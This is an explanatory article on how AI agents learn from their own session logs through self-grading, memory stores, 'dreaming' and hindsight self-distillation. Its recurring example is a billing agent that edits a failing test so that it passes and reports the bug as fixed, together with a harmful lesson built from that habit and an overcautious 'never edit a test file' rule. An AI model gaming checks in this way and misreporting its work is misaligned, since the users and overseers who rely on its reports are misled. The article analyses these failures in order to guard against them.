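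The remedies that worked brought in outside information. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when performance peaks, which a developer can detect with a small set of problems with known answers. Rahman and colleagues got a Llama model to learn from majority votes by first training it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked reasoning that led to correct answers. Training on the votes then helped the model use what it had learned from those sources.

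Asking a model to check its answers can work better than rewarding its confidence. He and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A small model that already followed instructions well improved from above 60% accuracy to over 80% by learning from its own checks. This result is consistent with the sceptical argument, because the puzzle contains everything needed to check a solution, whereas a grader that doesn't know the company's invoice rule lacks information it needs.

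### How wrong votes can still help

One result seems to contradict the idea that training on majority votes only reinforces existing answers. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that the majority answer was almost always wrong, and it still got better at other maths problems.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why wrong votes may do little harm. Training combines the updates from many problems and applies them to the same weights. With batches of 64 or more problems, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong vote has little effect by itself. Wrong votes matter only if they push the weights in a common direction, and the researchers found that they didn't in five models.

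To show this, they compared the direction of each update with the direction of training on the true answers. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative score means the update points away from the true-answer direction. Majority-vote updates scored about 1 after a correction for sampling noise. The researchers then reversed some of the true labels. Reversing about 20% at random left the score at about 1, but reversing the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones lowered it to 0.29. Reversing about 31% by that rule pushed the score below zero.

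Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on majority votes among its own answers and, in a separate run, on the true answers. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of a single attempt by 23.7 points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from true answers. But when the model voted over 64 attempts, training on majority votes raised its accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. Most of the gain from self-training therefore came from making single attempts agree more often with the vote the model could already produce.

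The model corrected some wrong majority answers during training. Among the hardest problems, 66 started with a wrong majority answer, and 13 of these had a right one after training, about three times the rate expected from sampling noise. This is consistent with the information limit, because a method that the model uses correctly on one problem can help it correct a wrong majority on another. However, the evidence comes from short runs of a single model, and Wilson and colleagues found that small errors had already begun to accumulate over nine steps.

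An agent's mistaken self-grades are less likely to cancel out. A grader that accepts every passing test will accept tests the agent edited to pass in many sessions, and a mistaken rule about leap years will affect every function that handles dates. Similar common rules caused trouble in the experiment. Voting is also harder to apply to agents, because a long session rarely ends in one short answer to compare with others. Even when attempts can be compared, *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), which develops label-free training for agents, warns that high agreement doesn't always mean correctness.

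### What a reply or a checked outcome adds

The sceptical argument fully applies only when a model learns from its own judgement alone. In their survey, Yang, Xerri and colleagues similarly distinguish between data that a model generates from its own parameters and data that it collects by acting in an environment. In session logs, a user's reply falls between a model's grade of its own work and a checked outcome, and we can estimate how much each one adds.

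In the invented log from earlier, 20% of responses are bad, and users complain about 30% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. If nothing else in the log, and nothing the model knows, helps to tell good responses from bad ones, the uncertainty about whether a response is good or bad is 0.72 bits before seeing whether the user complained.

| Evidence | New information about success |
|---|---|
| Self-grade alone | 0 bits |
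| Whether the user complains | About 0.06 bits |
| A check that is always right | 0.72 bits |

Knowing whether the user complains removes about 9% of the uncertainty about whether the response was good. The words of a complaint can add much more information. For example, a user might state the company's invoice rule, which the model could not have learned by grading itself.

A grader from another model family can also add information, because it may have learned facts that the agent hasn't. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* takes its reward from such a model for this reason.

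He et al. argue that compilers and proof checkers stay equally reliable as a model's work becomes more sophisticated, unlike rewards based on the model's own confidence. This advantage of checked outcomes matters more as the agent improves, but it is lost if the agent can change the check, as the billing agent did.

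## Writing lessons into memory

A user's reply or a checked outcome can improve later sessions only if the agent retains the lesson. The way that takes the least compute is to write the lesson into a memory store without changing the weights. To do this, a model has to choose which sessions to read, compare work that went well with work that didn't, write a rule, merge it with existing rules, and retrieve it when it applies to a later task.

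### Choosing and comparing sessions

Looking at complaints is an efficient way to find mistakes. In the invented log used earlier, a response that drew a complaint was three times as likely to be bad as the average response. But an agent that learned only from complaints would learn little about what works.

ReasoningBank learns from both successes and failures, but it uses self-grades to tell them apart, so grading mistakes carry over into its stored lessons. With the invented grader from the earlier example, a 40% success rate and one lesson per session, a third of the "strategies" would come from failed work and 9% of the "pitfalls" from successful work. Some of those lessons would still be sound, since a failed session can contain good steps.

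The lessons helped on balance, even with self-graded labels. Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, and compared it with a store of raw trajectories and a store of workflows from successful sessions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Model | No memory | Raw trajectories | Workflows | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank, five attempts per task |
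|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 |

Agents using ReasoningBank scored 4.6 to 8.3 points higher than agents without memory and finished in fewer steps. These gains already reflect any damage from wrong grades. Measuring that damage would require building two stores from the same sessions, one using self-grades and the other using true outcomes.

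For the last column, the agent attempted each task five times and compared the trajectories before writing lessons. Comparing attempts helps the agent locate a mistake by showing the step where they differ. In the billing task, one attempt might edit the test and another repair the function. The comparison would show this difference, but both attempts would end with passing tests, so the agent would still need the original test or the user's reply to determine which one to copy.

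Raw trajectories helped by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, which fits a software developer's report in *Agentics*. theahura (2026) found "zero performance benefit" on software tasks from letting agents search their old transcripts when they had other sources of context, a surprising result for a developer whose company had built a product around the idea. theahura also found little benefit in mining transcripts automatically unless a person was involved, which is harder to reconcile with ReasoningBank's results. One possible reason is that a coding agent can already read the code and its documentation, so a lesson helps only if it contains something those sources lack.

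### The anatomy of a lesson

The three parts of a ReasoningBank item are enough for an agent to use it. To check or correct a lesson, a developer also needs to know when it applies and where it came from. A full entry for the billing session could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | When a test fails, repair the function. Ask before editing a test. |
| Scope | Requests to fix a bug in code that already has tests. Does not apply when the user asks for a new test or changes the required behaviour. |
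| Reason | An edited test can pass while the function is still wrong. |
| Evidence | The billing session, in which the user objected to the edited test. |
| Status | One session and one user. Not yet tried on another task. |

The same log can produce much worse advice. If the user had left without replying and the grader had relied on the last test output, the session would have counted as a success, and the model would have looked for a strategy worth repeating. It might have written, "If a date test fails, update the expected value," which accurately describes how the agent got the test to pass.

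A model that saw the user's complaint could make the opposite mistake and write, "Never edit a test file." This lesson would prevent the original fault, but the agent would also refuse to add a test when a user asked for one, and it would leave an outdated test in place after the company changed its invoice rule.

| Lesson | How to catch the fault |
|---|---|
| "Repair the function; ask before editing a test." | No fault in ordinary use, but a trial with no user present would show that the agent needs a fallback, such as leaving the test alone and reporting the problem |
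| "If a date test fails, update the expected value." | Read the file changes in the source session, or apply the lesson to an old bug and run the original test on the result |
| "Never edit a test file." | Search the logs for sessions in which a user asked for a change to a test and accepted it |

Tracking how often a lesson leads to success seems like an easy way to weed out bad ones. A common formula starts every lesson at one half and moves it as evidence comes in:

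score = (successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

Suppose the agent uses the harmful lesson eight times. The tests pass every time because the agent has edited them, so the lesson scores 9/10. Repairing a function is harder, so the good lesson might succeed in five of eight uses and score 6/10. A store that ranked lessons by self-graded success would rank the harmful one above the good one. If the original tests decided the outcome, and the harmful lesson failed all eight times, it would score 1/10.

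Keeping such a record also requires knowing which lessons the agent used. The prompt in *EvolveR* (2025; ICML 2026) requires the agent to list the principles it is applying, give each a description and a "triple form", and explain how each contributes to the answer. If past experience isn't enough, the agent searches for documents before it reasons from the principles. The list shows which principles to inspect when an answer is wrong, although a model can name a principle that had little influence on its answer.

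EvolveR also trains the policy, so the agent learns to use the principles it stores. Its prompt for writing reasoning trajectories includes the question, the relevant documents and the answer. Like STaR's hints, these include information that an agent working from ordinary session logs would not have.

### Merging new lessons with old ones

Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept this step simple, so ReasoningBank adds new items without changing the old ones. This becomes a weakness when facts change. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which an agent with append-only memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. If the billing company switched from payment dates to invoice dates, an append-only store would contain both rules, and the agent might retrieve the old one.

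Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works*, the documentation for a commercial memory service, describes one solution. The service assigns a topic key to each fact or instruction. When a new entry has the same key as an old one, searches return the new entry, but the service keeps the old version and the original conversation. Records of events accumulate, since a later event, such as a second software release, doesn't make an earlier one untrue.

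This would handle the new invoice rule well, but the newest entry isn't always right. The harmful lesson about date tests would replace the good one if it shared a key and came later. A mistaken user could also overwrite a correct fact by insisting that February 2100 has 29 days. A safer merge would compare the evidence behind the two entries, so that a lesson based on passing an edited test could not replace one based on a user's explicit correction. Sometimes both rules are right under different conditions, and the merged lesson needs to state both. For example, the agent should repair the function when it is broken and update the test when the requirement has changed.

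Merging can also destroy useful detail. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025) builds up the text in a model's context through a cycle of generation, reflection and curation. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) argues that any fixed procedure of this kind tends to make the text too short or too long for some tasks. Its system revises the procedure along with the lessons, and the resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. The paper reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs, but training accuracy doesn't show that the lessons work on new tasks. When weaker models used contexts written by strong ones, performance dropped, though by 4–7% less than with earlier methods, so a company that changes models should retest its old lessons.

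### Retrieving a lesson

A correct lesson has no effect if the agent never sees it. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes this failure on Continual-ARC, a benchmark that tests whether agents improve with experience. One system had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it selected only six memory entries before seeing each task. The right rule was among them on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available, so the stored rules could have helped on at most 26% of those occasions, even if the agent had applied them perfectly.

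The wording of a lesson affects how easily a search finds it. If the model saves the billing lesson under the title "date errors in invoices", a similarity search may miss it when a tax-rounding test fails, even though the rule applies equally well there. A title such as "failing tests after a bug report" would cover both cases.

Loading a lesson into every session avoids having to search for it, but a wrong lesson then affects every session. As a compromise, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its automatic memory, which serve as an index to the rest, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). Keeping this part short also helps the model follow it, because models follow long instruction files less closely, according to Claude Code's documentation.

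Some models often don't check their memory store unless prompted. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read its memory files before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read the files first and test its guesses about past errors nearly doubled its score.

### Dreaming

An agent that writes notes during a session has to guess what will matter later. A model that reads the log afterwards can use the outcome and compare several sessions. Researchers at Letta and UC Berkeley proposed doing this in the idle time between interactions, and called it "sleep-time compute". In May 2026, Anthropic offered a version called dreaming as a research preview on its Managed Agents platform.

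Dreaming is a background job that, according to The Decoder, reads a memory store and, optionally, up to 100 past sessions. It writes a new, reorganised store without duplicates or outdated entries and leaves the original intact. The developer can apply the changes automatically or review them first. According to workshop notes published by A2X, a coordinating agent assigns a sub-agent to each session, and the sub-agents check facts and add dates and identifiers.

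Anthropic says that dreaming can find patterns that a single agent would miss, including recurring mistakes, preferences shared across a team, and workflows that agents converge on. The workflows need caution, because agents can converge on a bad habit. Suppose ten coding sessions end with an edited test, and one user objects while the other nine don't comment on the edit. A good dreaming run would give weight to the objection rather than count the other nine sessions as successes and recommend editing tests.

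A developer comparing the two stores would see the new recommendation as a single added line. That line might look reasonable out of context, so the developer would have to open at least one of the source sessions to see what the agent had changed.

Harvey, a company that builds AI tools for lawyers, reported that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests with dreaming. That doesn't show how reliable the agents became, since a rise from 2% to 12% would be sixfold. The lessons Harvey mentions include workarounds for particular file types and patterns for using particular tools. Lessons like these are well suited to learning from logs, because a tool's output usually shows whether a workaround succeeded.

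### Anthropic's memory study

In November 2026, Anthropic published *The components of agent memory*, a set of experiments on memory and dreaming. One used a database task from Continual Learning Bench. Claude answered a series of questions, each in a new session, and received the correct answer after each one. It could keep notes in a folder that persisted between sessions.

IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports that memory raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838 and Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833. Sonnet 4.6's notes were scattered files of untested guesses, while Opus 4.7 began to mark which facts it had checked, and most of Opus 5's entries included both a rule and how the model knew it was right. But because the model received the correct answers, the experiment shows how well Claude can use reliable feedback. An agent that had to grade its own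 answers would sometimes record a wrong answer as confirmed.

Anthropic also gave the models fixed rules for taking notes, one at a time. Simply being told that a memory folder was available had clearly improved the results of Opus 5 and Opus 4.7, but 机器之心 reports that they lost most of the benefit of memory when the rule was to record only failures. A likely reason is that a model can learn how the database works from a confirmed answer, while a list of mistakes only rules out some possibilities.

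This result complicates the earlier advice to trust a grader's rejections more than its acceptances. A developer who took that advice to the extreme would save only lessons from failures and might lose most of the gain. But the successes in the database task were real. If a third of the recorded successes were failures, as in the invented example, leaving out all the recorded successes would lose less of the gain. It seems better to keep both kinds of lessons but require stronger evidence for a "success".

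#### The Pokémon comparison

Another experiment used *Pokémon Red*, a long video game in which badges mark the player's progress. Each model had a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. The much newer Claude Fable 5 had won four badges and had nine files in two folders, plus a top-level summary that some accounts count as a tenth file. The Hungarian outlet Qubit, in *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), reports that the notes came to nearly a million characters for Sonnet 3.7 and about 43,000 for Fable 5.

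Sonnet 3.7 often created a new file for each battle, item and character. The notes went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more time managing them. In one 17-step stretch, it created six files and deleted nine without moving in the game. Fable 5 saved plans, strategies and rules it had tried, and left out anything it could read off the screen, such as its money or location.

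The comparison doesn't prove that fewer notes lead to better play. Fable 5 is a stronger model in general and might have won even with Sonnet 3.7's folder. Thomas also points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic describes one game per model, which is too few for a statistical comparison.

Even Fable 5's notes included a rule based on little evidence. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, a very easy Pokémon to catch, the model changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then wrote that it should change the timing after three failures. If each throw had a one-in-three chance of working, a change with no effect would still appear to work immediately a third of the time. Recording "worked once" in an evidence field would warn the model in a later session not to rely on the rule.

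#### The mistaken map note

Anthropic got a better test of dreaming when Claude noted the wrong location for a landmark. The player crosses Mt. Moon, a cave system in the game, from west to east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road behind. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center to find its way but recorded it as being on the east side, so when Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain.

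With that note in memory, Claude fell from the ledge three times, retreated to the previous town, and never reached Cerulean City on the other side. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same memory folder. Claude compared its notes with the session log, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. With the corrected notes, it went straight back to the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

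Both runs began with the same notes, so the correction explains the difference more convincingly than it would in a comparison between two models, but this is still only one example. The log also contained what Claude needed to find the error, which won't always be true. In the silent billing session, a dreaming job could discover from the file changes that the test had been edited, but it could not discover an invoice rule that the session never mentioned.

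#### Dreaming over a large collection

Anthropic also tested whether more dreaming produces better memory. Agents built a wiki, or linked set of pages, from about 350,000 internal documents of Stainless, a software company Anthropic had acquired. Claude then answered 25 questions using only the wiki, and the share of grading criteria it met rose from 13% with 2 dreaming sessions to 48% with 128. Search alone reached 53%, and search combined with the wiki reached 61% with about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. The wiki worked best as a guide to the original documents.

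Condensing records didn't always help. In one legal task, Claude turned 115 kilobytes of documents into a 203-kilobyte wiki. In another, several agents wrote contract clauses into one shared table and overwrote each other's work, and a brief based on that wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude reviewed the failures and rewrote the instructions so that one agent handled each contract and quoted its clauses word for word. The next brief covered more facts. This suggests that lessons should keep the user's exact words as evidence and link each rule to its session, so that a later merge can recover details a summary left out.

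This checking takes computing time. Qubit reports that the researchers recommend checking notes more often if they are likely to go out of date or if the model uses them frequently. The billing company's invoice rule would need more frequent checks for both reasons.

### Versions and rollback

Some bad lessons will get past every check, so a developer needs a way to notice and remove them. Lorica suggests comparing the agent with an identical copy whose memory is wiped between tasks, and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. For the billing agent, the developer would have to measure accuracy with the original tests, because an agent that follows the harmful lesson will pass the edited ones.

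Versioned memory keeps earlier states of the store so that developers can go back to them. Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* describes a system that stores memories as files and logs every change. Developers can trace where a memory came from, restore an earlier version, or delete content. They can also make an organisation-wide store read-only, which prevents one agent's mistaken lesson from reaching other agents. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on an Anthropic talk, the history records which agent made each change, when, and in which session.

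Suppose a dreaming job on Monday writes version 8 of the store, adding twelve good lessons and the harmful one about date tests. A developer notices the problem on Friday. Restoring version 7 would remove the harmful lesson, but also the twelve good ones. If the history links each entry to its source, the developer can delete only the harmful one. The developer should then check any lessons drawn from sessions that used version 8, because the harmful lesson may have produced others like it. Someone also has to find and reverse the agent's edits to tests in the company's code that week, because correcting the store doesn't undo them.

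## Training the weights on hindsight

Training can put a correction into the weights, so the agent doesn't have to retrieve it. In the simplest method, the agent learns directly from the user's reply, without a written lesson.

### The algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues start with the conversation so far (x), the model's response (y) and the user's next message (o). Their method has four steps:

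1. Record the probability the model gave each token of y when it had only x and the earlier tokens of y in view.
2. Add o to the prompt and compute the probabilities of the same tokens again. The prompt introduces o as a future user message and adds, "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt." The model doesn't write a new response.
3. Subtract the first log-probability from the second. The result is the token's advantage:

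A_i = log p(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log p(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

4. Adjust the weights so that, without o in the prompt, tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage become less probable. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

The table applies this to the earlier YES-or-NO example, in which the model answered "YES, water is wet". It uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

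| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

The comma receives most of the penalty because the response departs from the instruction there. Each later token is scored with the comma already in place, and after "YES," even the hindsight teacher predicts a sentence about water. A single grade of "bad" for the whole response would have penalised the correct YES as much as the comma.

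The same update is also a form of self-distillation, because it reduces the KL divergence from the policy to the hindsight teacher. In the earlier file-choice example, the user's reply changed the probabilities of the two files from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.9. The advantages are therefore log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08 for the test file and log(0.9/0.2) = +1.50 for the function. Their average, weighted by how often the policy makes each choice, is

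0.8 × (−2.08) + 0.2 × 1.50 = −1.36

The average advantage in that example is −1.36, exactly the negative of the KL divergence. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that scaling each sampled token's update by its advantage changes the weights, on average, in the same way as minimising the divergence directly. The updates shrink as training succeeds. Once the policy opens the test file with probability 0.3, the advantage of that choice is only −1.10, and it reaches zero when the policy matches the teacher.

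The teacher and the policy share weights, so the method treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update. Otherwise, training could reduce the difference between their probabilities by teaching the model to ignore the complaint.

### The link to hidden preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect the advantage to a reward r, which stands for preferences that the user never states in full. They assume that users tend to send messages that bring them more reward:

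p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) × exp( r(x, y, o) )

They also assume that the model uses the reply as Bayes' rule would:

p(y | x, o) ∝ p(y | x) × p(o | x, y)

Under these assumptions, seeing the reply multiplies the probability of the whole response by exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y), where Z is the average of exp(r) over the replies the user might send before the response is known. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the user's actual replies to that response gives

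average advantage of the response = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

The advantage equals the hidden reward minus a correction that depends on the response, so a response with a higher reward doesn't necessarily have a higher advantage.

The second assumption has a bigger problem. Suppose the billing agent edits the test half the time and repairs the function half the time, and the user complains after 90% of the edits and 10% of the repairs. By Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the probability of an edit from 50% to 90%, but training needs the complaint to lower it. The actual prompt can do this because it presents the complaint as guidance for an answer, rather than as evidence about which answer the user received.

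Kleine Buening and colleagues call their assumptions "clearly idealized". The result helps interpret the method, but evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

### SDPO

Hübotter and colleagues introduced their version, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in January 2026. It learns from programming errors and successful attempts instead of user replies. At each position, it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens, so it can directly raise the probability of a better token that the student didn't write.

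The main test used 131 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench v6 benchmark. SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The model practised on the same problems it was scored on, using a random half of the final tests, so this result doesn't show transfer to new problems. On science questions and tool-use tasks with separate test sets, SDPO reached 70.2% overall and GRPO 66.6%. The environment in those tasks reported only success or failure, so the teacher's extra context was a successful attempt at the same question.

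The researchers also varied what the teacher saw on the programming problems:

| Teacher's extra context | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the student | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding the student's failed attempt to the prompt made the teacher more likely to repeat it. The teacher's own answers produced the same error output as the student's 30% of the time, up from 10% without the attempt. Leaving out the failed attempt may be harder with user replies, since a message such as "You changed the test" often makes sense only next to the work it criticises.

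With both kinds of feedback, the student ended up more accurate than its teacher had been at the start, because the teacher improves along with the shared weights. However, the teacher has to change slowly. A teacher that always used the newest weights reached at best 36.1%, and training eventually diverged, while one that used a slowly moving average of the weights reached 49.3%.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used the same mechanism with an expert demonstration or a source text as the extra context. The model got every detail right on 89% of questions about natural disasters that happened after its original training, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. So the mechanism can add facts as well as change habits, but it needs a good source for those facts.

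The method also needs a model that can use the extra context. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. Even successful student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues reduced this by excluding the first few tokens of each answer from training.

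### Training on real conversations

In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues applied SDPO to 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the filtered collection described earlier. The conversations contained about 50,000 interactions, each with a response and the user's next message. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows general instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the responses, and IFEval tests how well it follows precise format instructions. The hard prompts are mostly maths and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

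| Model and training | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| SDPO, filtered chats | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| SDPO, unfiltered chats | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| SDPO, filtered chats | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

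With filtered chats, the 8-billion-parameter model improved on all four tests. The gains were small, and the researchers give no margins of error. With unfiltered chats, its AlpacaEval gain fell from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its score on hard prompts dropped slightly. The smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard prompts.

The last row shows why a developer shouldn't simply fine-tune on old sessions. Ordinary fine-tuning makes every token of a logged answer more probable, even if the user complained about that answer. In the billing session, it would train the agent to open the test file, edit it and report success. SDPO can use the same session to make those actions less likely. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two methods, though, because many of the logged answers came from older models that were worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests.

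GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote all of the logged answers, so Qwen learned from complaints about other models' work. Correcting for this would require the probabilities those models assigned to their own tokens. The collections don't include them, so the researchers applied the formula as if Qwen had written the answers. Qwen learns little from a complaint about a mistake it would never make, while logs of its own work would contain the mistakes it needs to correct. The gains could therefore be larger for an agent learning from its own logs, but this experiment didn't test that.

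User messages are also often unrelated to the previous answer. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the email's tokens got advantages close to zero. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages. These examples suggest that the method ignores many changes of topic, though the researchers sometimes saw a weak positive signal after one.

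#### Personalisation

The same study tested whether a model could adapt to one person's taste. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who preferred short, casual text for beginners. Its summaries beat the untrained model's in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in more than 95% after 200. When the user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, the model quickly adapted.

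But Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries. As the user, it was told to comment only on how well each response matched the stated preferences, so nearly every reply contained relevant feedback. As the judge, it had to ignore factual accuracy. A later test on broader requests used Claude Haiku 4.5 for both roles. The tests show that the model can quickly learn a consistent style from clear feedback, but real users give less feedback, and theirs is less clear.

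### Scores and hints for agents

A chat user's reply usually concerns the answer just above it, but an agent may take hundreds of actions before its user says anything. Training an agent therefore also requires finding the action that needs to change. OpenClaw-RL, the system by Wang and colleagues, pairs each agent turn with the tool output or user message that followed and learns from the pair in two ways.

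The first route uses the evaluative score described earlier as a reward for the whole turn. A judge model scores the turn several times, and the majority vote sets the reward. The second route condenses any directive signal into a short written hint. The same model, with that hint in its prompt, serves as the hindsight teacher. The system trains on both signals with equal weight.

Some hints change token probabilities so much that training becomes unstable. OpenClaw-RL therefore limits the log-probability difference for each token. The limit is 1 for personal agents, so the comma's −2.64 would count as −1. The system also generates several hints and picks the one whose teacher shares the most top-ranked tokens with the student. This helped in tests, but it could favour hints that involve only a small change.

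Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent's first response met the user's preference three times in a row.

| Method | One model for all three users | Separate model for each user |
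|---|---|---|
| Reward and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Reward only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Memory store (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints alone were slow, which fits the researchers' point that many turns contain no usable correction. The combination was fastest, but with a separate model for each user it hardly beat a memory store. The evaluation was also fairly easy. Qwen3-32B played all the users, the tasks came from a set of maths word problems, and the preferences concerned surface features such as bold text, length and phrases like "well done!" Learning such preferences is a different kind of problem from learning not to edit a test.

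The billing session shows a weakness in pairing each turn with the next message. The user's complaint follows the agent's closing message, so the hint would apply to that message and not to the turn in which the agent opened the test file. Training might make the agent less likely to announce a fix, but the edit scores +1, so training would also make it more likely to edit the test again.

### Putting the hint where the mistake happened

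Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its coding model with the hint placed at the faulty turn, according to the company's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026). Some training sessions ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a reward for the final result gave little information about any single decision.

In Cursor's example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward. For training, Cursor inserts a reminder listing the available tools just before the bad call. The reminder makes the wrong tool less probable and a valid one more probable, and the student learns from that change for this turn only. Reinforcement learning on the whole session continues at the same time.

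In the billing session, the equivalent hint would go just before the agent opens the test file and would read, "Repair the function and leave the test alone." The teacher's preference for repairing the function would then apply to the decision that caused the problem.

Cursor says it used the method in a large training run, for behaviour ranging from coding style to communication, but it doesn't report how much the hints improved the model. Its examples come from training sessions, not from customers' logs.

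Sallade and Scharfstein (2026), in *Productionizing self-distillation methods*, describe similar work at Applied Compute, which trains models for other companies. They say the method suits stored production logs because it can learn from a single session that nobody can replay. The company is describing its own practice and gives no benchmark results, but it includes an example of what can go wrong even with a well-placed hint.

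An airline customer gave a user ID and asked to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent tried to look up a reservation without a reservation number. The researchers inserted a description of the tool just before the mistake and compared the student's token probabilities with the teacher's. Most of the differences were noise or style, such as the teacher's preference for "I" over "My" in one sentence. A judge then selected the tokens relevant to the failed lookup, such as those that made the agent ask for information instead of calling the tool, and training used only those.

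Sallade and Scharfstein also report runs that seemed to be going well while the model learned the wrong thing. In one case, the target behaviour improved within ten steps, but the gain didn't carry over because the model had memorised a narrow dataset or picked up an unrelated habit from the teacher. They suggest first comparing the model's answers with and without the hint, because training on a hint that doesn't improve the answer won't teach the model anything useful.

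*EDGE* (2026) builds a similar check into training by distilling the extra context only when it brings a verified improvement. This protects against useless hints but requires a way to score the agent's attempts. In the billing task, that score would again have to come from the original test.

### When the agent never takes the right action

The model may still learn very little from a good hint in the right place. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways to train a student from a teacher with extra context. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the trajectory and the teacher scores it. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the trajectory and the student learns to reproduce it. SDPO is on-policy when the model learns from its own new attempts, so the teacher scores only text that the student wrote.

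Suppose the billing agent almost never opens the file with the function. The teacher can still raise the probability of opening it, because the agent could have opened it when it chose the test file. But the teacher can't teach the agent how to write the repair until the agent starts writing one.

Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, found this problem in maths. They grouped questions by how often a model got them right in 128 attempts. On-policy distillation worked better on questions the model got right more than 60% of the time. On questions it never got right, on-policy distillation brought only marginal gains, while off-policy distillation helped substantially. In another test, models learned invented facts with answers of 4 to 32 tokens. On-policy training took longer to teach longer answers, as expected if the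 model has to produce the first part of an answer before it can learn the next. Off-policy training taught answers of all lengths quickly.

This matters for session logs because an agent's failures often come from tasks where it rarely produces the right behaviour. But off-policy training teaches the student what to do after the teacher's actions, and the student may reach different situations when it works alone.

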